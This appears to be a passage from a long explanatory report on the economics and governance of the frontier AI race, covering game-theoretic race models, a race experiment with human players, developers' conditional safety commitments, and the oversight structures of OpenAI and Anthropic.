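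While the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is higher, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that they are rational, the race always ends at some limited level of technology. Even then, the competing firms go at least as far as a monopolist would.

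The outlook is worse when firms can't observe each other well. If a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the firm falls behind, so both may race until disaster strikes. Each would also prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds hidden capabilities to a related model, where they make pacing even harder.

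### Eighteen months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a rule that bound them all. The calculation covers a "takeoff period" that begins when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes three identical developers, who each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Going more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability.

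Each developer tries to maximise

(chance of survival) × (discount for arriving late) × (B + Πp)

B is the company's value if there is no catastrophe, Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the chance of winning that prize. Gan sets the prize at three times B. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys everything for all of them. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

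Gan then works out the hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce risk before a developer will accept it. Gan measures this risk as cumulative hazard, the total over the whole takeoff period.

Under a common rule, all developers wait together, so none loses ground. A month's wait only delays profits by a month, and Gan sets the cost of that at 0.25 percent. If each developer decides for itself but speed doesn't help win the prize, a developer that waits bears the full cost of waiting but removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. This hazard externality triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. If speed does help win the prize, waiting also worsens the developer's odds, which adds another 7.5 points and raises the hurdle to about 8.3 percent.

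| Situation | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts its own hazard in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

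The common rule's research share of 0.06 percent amounts to very slow pacing rather than a halt, because computing power doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. By month 69, each developer has nearly 3,000 times the capacity it started with, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing developer uses for research at the start. If the rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

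The rule also serves the developers' own interests, since Gan chose the research share that maximises their joint payoff. The calculation leaves out losses to everyone else.

### How much is the contest to blame?

The chance of catastrophe differs by 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule. Gan removes the commercial contest and the hazard externality one at a time to find how much of this gap each accounts for.

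Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91 percent, and leaves only 6 points for removing the externality. Removing the externality first cuts the risk from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

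The order matters because the two forces, the contest and the developer's undercounting of the hazard, multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard demands three times as much safety before it will wait, whatever its reason for hurrying. The contest adds 2.5 points to that requirement when the developer counts its own hazard in full, and 7.5 points when it counts a third. Removing either force weakens the other, but removing only one would not make developers put half of their computing power into research.

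The split between the contest and the externality also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest before the externality closes 69 percent of the gap, and removing it after closes 20 percent. The contest's average share is 44 percent, so the externality explains slightly more than half of the gap.

### What one careful developer achieves

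If one developer adopts the common rule's pace on its own, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, because each now has a better chance at the prize and less to gain from more speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. A milder limit adopted by one developer achieves a similar share. If one developer limits its research to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

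Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm slowing down alone. They find that if a firm credibly promises to go slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times B, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

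Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't replace a limit on speed. When developers in Gan's model must each give 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. Adding a common limit on research lowers this to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

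### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing developers devote half of their computing power to research, then made the contest just strong enough to produce that behaviour, so the model is not evidence that the real contest is this strong. Gan does show that if developers would devote so much computing power to research despite so much danger, impatience and the hazard externality can't be the only reasons.

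If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lower, below about 12 percent, those two forces alone would push developers past the 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk between 5 and 10 percent. Gan argues that the model should use a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. Still, someone who accepts the surveys' figures can explain the hurry without assuming fierce competition.

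The case for slowing down also depends on safety researchers learning over time. If they learned nothing, delay would only mean more months of living with dangerous models, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. In Gan's analysis, when safety research becomes more productive, developers race faster, which offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

Real developers also differ from one another more than those in the models do. The three developers in Gan's model have the same computing power, the same prize to win and the same tolerance for delay. DeepSeek and Google are not so alike, and a developer that is half a year behind may behave quite differently from one that is level with its rivals.

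In all these models, safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, but in practice it can also help a company win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider earns back part of what it spends on safety. Competition among the firms that buy access, unlike competition among developers, generally leads to more safety investment.

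Competition can improve safety when safer products sell better, but this applies mainly to harms that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should produce plenty of work on ordinary accidents. It also finds that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers seem unlikely to pay for a three-month delay that makes loss of control slightly less likely. Their demand for safety is therefore mostly a reason for developers to invest in safety, and gives them little reason to slow down.

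### Resources, patience and fear

**Resources** make a developer safer when they give it a lead that others can't close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any level of safety, because that developer can afford both to win and to be careful. Cheaper computing power for everyone can reduce safety if more capable systems take enough extra effort to make safe. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the number of firms. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when there are few firms, and above the critical number they make it more dangerous. Meta's advertising money may therefore do more for safety if Meta is well ahead than if it is trying to catch up.

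**Patience** matters less than one might expect. If Gan's three developers didn't mind waiting for their profits at all, the racing hurdle would fall only from about 8.3 to 7.5 percent, because the prize accounts for nearly all of the hurdle. Fudenberg and Koh also find excessive risk among patient firms. As long as the race continues, a founder who thinks in decades may act much like an impatient shareholder. But under a common rule, impatience is the only reason left to hurry, so a patient owner would accept a much longer delay. Danger may also make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner, who find that people facing a higher existential risk discount the future more and invest less in reducing the risk.

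Fear can either slow a developer down or speed it up, depending on what it is afraid of. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a team that dreads an accident far more than losing has low enmity. If both teams in the two-team race have low enmity, they take full precautions. But a team that thinks a rival would use AI to dominate the world has high enmity, and it will cut its own safety precautions to prevent that. In Polborn's model, a frightened developer facing a single rival that is less afraid ends up just as reckless as that rival. Its fear gives it a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but hardly any reason to slow down before one exists.

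## Do developers that are behind take more risks?

Being behind can give a developer reasons to take more risks or fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning a race is worth 100, and that a shortcut adds 10 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning but makes one win in five worthless. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning can expect 80 if it is careful and 72 if it takes the shortcut, so it is better off being careful. A developer with a 20 percent chance can expect 20 if it is careful and 24 with the shortcut, so it is better off taking the risk. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model skimp on safety for much the same reason.

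But a shortcut is worth more in a close race. If two developers are level and the same shortcut adds 20 points, each expects 50 if it is careful and 56 if it takes the shortcut. So a leader whose rival is only weeks behind may hurry as much as the rival. A developer that is far behind may find that no shortcut is big enough, and give up.

### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play out such a race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

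Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round. They got 1 each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. After round five, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game averaged about nine rounds. The player whose company had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

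Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in points, if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

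| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player does better by making the same choice as their rival. Playing Unsafe against an Unsafe rival earns five times as much as playing Safe. Someone who dislikes risk could therefore choose Unsafe because they expect the other player to.

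### What the players did

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in the other two groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful than the 60 percent group, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict who would play Unsafe.

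The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In a simple regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to turn an even chance into 70 percent. In regressions that let the effects of past moves and race position interact, the figure was between 1.8 and 1.9. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally riskier than others, it was 1.3 and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). People probably respond to a rival's risk-taking, but it is unclear how strongly.

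The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. All the results about race position and the rival's last move come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers turned to when their original predictions failed.

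Fernández Domingos and Han then asked which strategies would spread in a population of 100 simulated players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. They allowed four strategies:

- always play Safe
- always play Unsafe
- start Safe, then copy the rival's last move
- start Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

When players strongly favor imitating those who earn more, "always Unsafe" dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, "start Unsafe, then copy" dominates at 60 percent, and "start Safe, then copy" dominates at 90 percent. "Always Safe" never lasts, because a rival can play Unsafe once and win by half a step with very little risk.

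This version of the model predicts far bigger differences between groups than real people showed. To match the data, the researchers had to make imitation very weak and have 5 percent of strategy changes happen at random. The model therefore shows that imitation could produce the observed pattern, but it isn't strong evidence that imitation did. It also can't test whether falling behind matters, since none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

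### From players to companies

The experiment makes it harder to blame unsafe development on reckless personalities. But the players were individuals competing for £2, with no board, customers or regulator to answer to. Unlike AI developers, they also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were.

Two features of the game limit the comparison further. A setback hurt only the winner, so at a maximum risk of 90 percent, staying half a step behind was the safest plan. In a real catastrophe, the losers would suffer too. The game also tied speed to danger, because Unsafe was always the faster choice. A company can decide how much safety testing to buy separately from how fast to do its research, and the experiment can't show whether a company that is behind would first give up extra testing or a slower pace.

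The experiment also had no comparison group of players who developed technology alone, so it can't measure how much competition itself adds to the risk.

### Knowing where rivals stand

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that secrecy makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model partly because of the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In the paper's own model of two developers, luck also affects who wins, and a number m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a lead helps. In a standard formula of this kind, the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)). A developer with a lead of 0.1 then wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100.

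In this model, developers that are behind cut more corners on safety than leaders do. Making capabilities public can make the race safer or more dangerous, because developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart but cut corners to get ahead when they learn that they are close. In a very decisive race, the second effect is larger, so secrecy is safer. In a less decisive race, the first effect is larger, and the race is usually safer when all developers know each other's positions than when each knows only its own.

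The leading American developers are close in capability, and they can see this from published test scores. This would be dangerous if a small lead were enough to win the race. Small leads don't seem to have been decisive so far, but recursive self-improvement could make them decisive.

Emery and colleagues also vary whose AI can cause the disaster. The race becomes riskier as more of the danger comes from the loser's system, because losers tend to be the weaker developers, who cut more corners, and because each developer is tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

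A comfortable lead doesn't guarantee caution either. The paper gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project put speed ahead of safety partly because Germany's progress was uncertain, but it kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war.

### When rivals hide their best models

Public test scores reveal little about the models that companies keep in-house. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines how this affects the speed at which firms develop AI. In its setup, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

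The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race, which the economists summarise in one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

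In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If the leader slows down to let its rival catch up but the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down.

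When pacing works, the leader waits while the laggard races to catch up, and then both advance at the same pace as safety. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits. The laggard's haste does no harm in this model, because only the most capable AI creates danger. If AIs a few months behind the frontier can still do great damage, Emery and colleagues' model is the better guide, because in it the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

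Suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, it gains three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

With the same constants as before and a constant risk of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but its value rises towards 0.417 the longer the rival takes to notice. Past a certain lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, so firms stop pacing. If the risk is high enough, firms keep pacing however long the lag is, but if it is low enough, they cheat however open they are with each other.

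Embedded evaluators who reported on a company's internal models would shorten the lag. Emery and colleagues warn that openness can make a decisive race worse, but developers in their model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that the race is close can tempt them to take more risks without helping them catch a cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep responding to each other, which seems closer to an industry in which companies release several models a year.

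### Safety promises that depend on rivals

At least three developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have made conditional commitments, which are safety promises they may relax if a rival does not keep a comparable one. These commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that tie a developer's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. The evaluation group METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including these three.

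OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, contains the plainest escape clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements." It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

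OpenAI could relax its safeguards and still pass its own check on overall risk, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the danger.

Google DeepMind used broader language in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Its reason was that some precautions do society much less good unless everyone takes them. For example, guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind has since published versions 3.0 and 3.1, whose terms may differ.

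### What became of Anthropic's promise to halt

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By its own account, this promise applied regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

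Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, sets out three situations in which rivals affect what the company must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
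| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay don't apply to models below that level.

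They also don't apply to a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A developer has the strongest incentive to hurry in that situation, which may also be the most likely one, given how close the leading companies are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its version history (2026) notes that it remains free to do so, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

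Anthropic's promises to invest in safety depend less on its rivals. It says that, whatever others do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish reports on the risks of its models, and fund ambitious security research. GovAI notes that the rewrite didn't lower any existing safeguard. But some expensive measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against theft.

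### Do conditional promises make the race safer?

Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

In Gan's simulation, one developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule does. This supports part of the argument, but not the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. For that to be true, the developers that carry on would probably have to be much more careless than the one that pauses, and the simulated developers are all alike.

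*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, describes a better defence, in which two firms sustain pacing by each promising to pace while the other does and to race forever if the other stops. The threat makes cheating unattractive. A firm that promised to pace whatever happened would give its rival less reason to hold back. This works only if the firms can see what each other is doing and both start out pacing, since neither will slow down if each waits for the other to do so first.

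The main objection is that if every developer has an escape clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. A second relaxes its rules until they are only slightly stricter, and a third does the same in response to the second. Each has followed its own policy, but all three end up at or near the lowest level of safety, much as the players do in Polborn's model. OpenAI's conditions could slow this decline, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic's three scenarios are less exposed to the problem because they can only require it to do more, but they require nothing extra when a rival is careless.

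Rewriting a promise also makes the next one less believable. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the old policy as depending on other companies, and calls the change "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. This matters especially for conditional promises, because a rival has little reason to hold back in return for a promise it doesn't expect Anthropic to keep.

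Mistakes are another danger. Two players who copy each other's last move can stay safe indefinitely, but if one of them plays Unsafe by accident, the other copies it and they then take turns playing Unsafe. A developer that wrongly believed a rival had dropped its safeguards could start the same cycle. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its judgment. Evaluators with access to several companies' internal models could settle some of those questions before anyone relaxed a safeguard.

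## Does a safety mission survive investors and competition?

A company can rewrite its safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A mission should be harder to drop if it is part of the company's legal structure and someone outside management has the power to defend it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a structure. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named for its mission, but no one outside the company has the power to defend that mission.

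### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duty to its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, must also weigh its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives Anthropic's mission as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director who votes to delay a dangerous model can therefore cite the mission if a shareholder complains about lost profit.

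The duty is much harder to enforce when directors neglect the mission. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it, so people who fear being harmed by a model can't take the directors to court. The law permits directors to be cautious but hardly compels them to be, since it also sets no minimum weight for the mission against profit.

### OpenAI's guardian

Both companies added a stronger protection, a guardian that investors don't choose and that has power over the board. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter count only three for-profit companies that have ever had one, according to a Fortune article about their research (Gioino, 2026). The third is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021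 those directors refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm the permanent right to sell it there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried thinks OpenAI's guardians failed in much the same way. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's directors kept control when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. On November 17, 2023, they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

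It isn't clear how far this was a defeat for safety. Worries about safety reportedly helped motivate the directors, but an independent review found a breakdown in trust, and those involved still disagree about what happened. It does show that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. Control now works like this:

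1. The Foundation appoints every director of the company.
2. The directors supervise the chief executive and can dismiss him.
3. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.
4. State attorneys general, who had to accept the restructuring, require the Foundation to focus on safety and security.

The committee's veto may be the most useful of these powers, because it could stop a single release without setting off another revolt. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves, and Fried says Altman selected the current board. Fried doesn't expect these directors to do anything drastic soon. He worries more about their successors, and about what happens when OpenAI sells shares to the public. If investors dislike the structure, he says, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the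 terms.

### Anthropic's guardian

Anthropic's founders designed a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to guard its mission. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts the number at four of seven.

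The trust can't fire Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees decided that a planned model was too dangerous, they could urge the directors they had elected to stop it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could overrule Amodei or dismiss him. Amodei's staff might then threaten to leave, as Altman's did. Bilanz says the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees therefore have to exert most of their influence through the board.

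It is unclear whether the trustees would recognise a dangerous model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees serving in October, when one seat was empty: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

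### What changed when Anthropic went public

Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and considers it the best feature of the design, because trustees who fear removal won't push the company too far. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* is more pessimistic about the same rule, concluding that Anthropic has never shown the trust could do anything shareholders dislike. Fried and the post mostly agree about how the rule works but disagree about whether the trust should be able to defy investors.

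When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, much of that power moved to the founders. Their special share carries no right to profits, but it keeps 50.1 percent of the vote however many shares the public buys. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The trust is therefore better protected from Wall Street than it was, but more exposed to the people it supervises.

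| | Anthropic since November 2026 | OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it elects | A majority | All |
| Who elects the rest | The founders, in practice | Nobody |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board |
| Who could weaken the guardian | Founders and employees together | Attorneys general, if they agree to new terms |

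Anthropic's arrangement depends on the founders staying and getting along. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so a quarrel could let investors decide. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower. The trust would still elect most directors, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company from then on.

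For now, the trust is not clearly separate from management. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, and the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### Investors without votes

Investors bought the shares even though, as Lichtenberg notes, the prospectus warned that their votes would generally not affect the outcome. That may be sensible. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that tech companies that went public with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Anthropic also warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, which should make it harder for shareholders to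 argue later that they didn't expect such caution.

But investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic's contracts may matter even more. Its commitments to buy computing power come to about six times the cash it had in October, so it can pay for them only if revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. If the founders used their 50.1 percent of the votes to slow the company down for a year, it would still owe its suppliers most of that money.

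OpenAI has been under this kind of pressure for longer. Fried says nobody ever judged its structure the best available, because the need for funds limited the choices at each step. In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap investors' returns and give anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. When Sutskever and his two co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they said its one product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever had been one of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman, but, as Gioino notes, he didn't give his own company a guardian, meaning an outside body with the job of stopping him if he changes his mind about safety. Rivals can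 also hire the company's people even though it has no product. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and the first chief executive, left in 2025 and joined Meta.

### Should a careful company stay at the frontier?

Investors and suppliers have this much influence only because these companies chose to compete at the frontier, which is expensive. Their leaders have an argument for that choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. Put as a series of steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

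1. Others will build powerful AI even if the careful company doesn't.
2. A careful company that succeeds can get the others to copy its safety practices.
3. Research on making advanced AI safe requires advanced models.
4. So a careful company does more good at the frontier than on the sidelines.

Even if others would build powerful AI anyway, a careful company can affect when they do. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a rival, so one frontier developer became two. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra firms bring AGI sooner and make it more likely to end in doom. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that this encourages other companies to do both.

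The belief can also be self-fulfilling, if each company hurries because it expects the others to. Amodei answers that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that there are other ways to slow China down. Still, in Gan's simulation, one developer's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a shared limit would. So if Anthropic had never existed, the race would probably have continued somewhat more slowly.

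Amodei calls the copying of safety practices a "race to the top", and in a second essay on pacing he explains how it works through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

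Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but has doubts about it. A candidate may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which gives the rejected company a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them wouldn't make the industry safe. And he points out that Amodei admits a company can lead on safety from second place or a tie for first. If so, the argument supports being good enough to attract staff and customers, but not necessarily building the most capable model.

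Amodei's account is also self-reported, and the passage Mowshowitz quotes doesn't name the practices that spread. One plausible example is embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept them, and OpenAI made the same promise soon after. Competition for recruits probably works best at spreading practices like this, which recruits admire and rivals can copy without falling behind. A company seems less likely to delay its next model by six months because a few candidates went elsewhere, especially since many researchers want to work on the strongest models.

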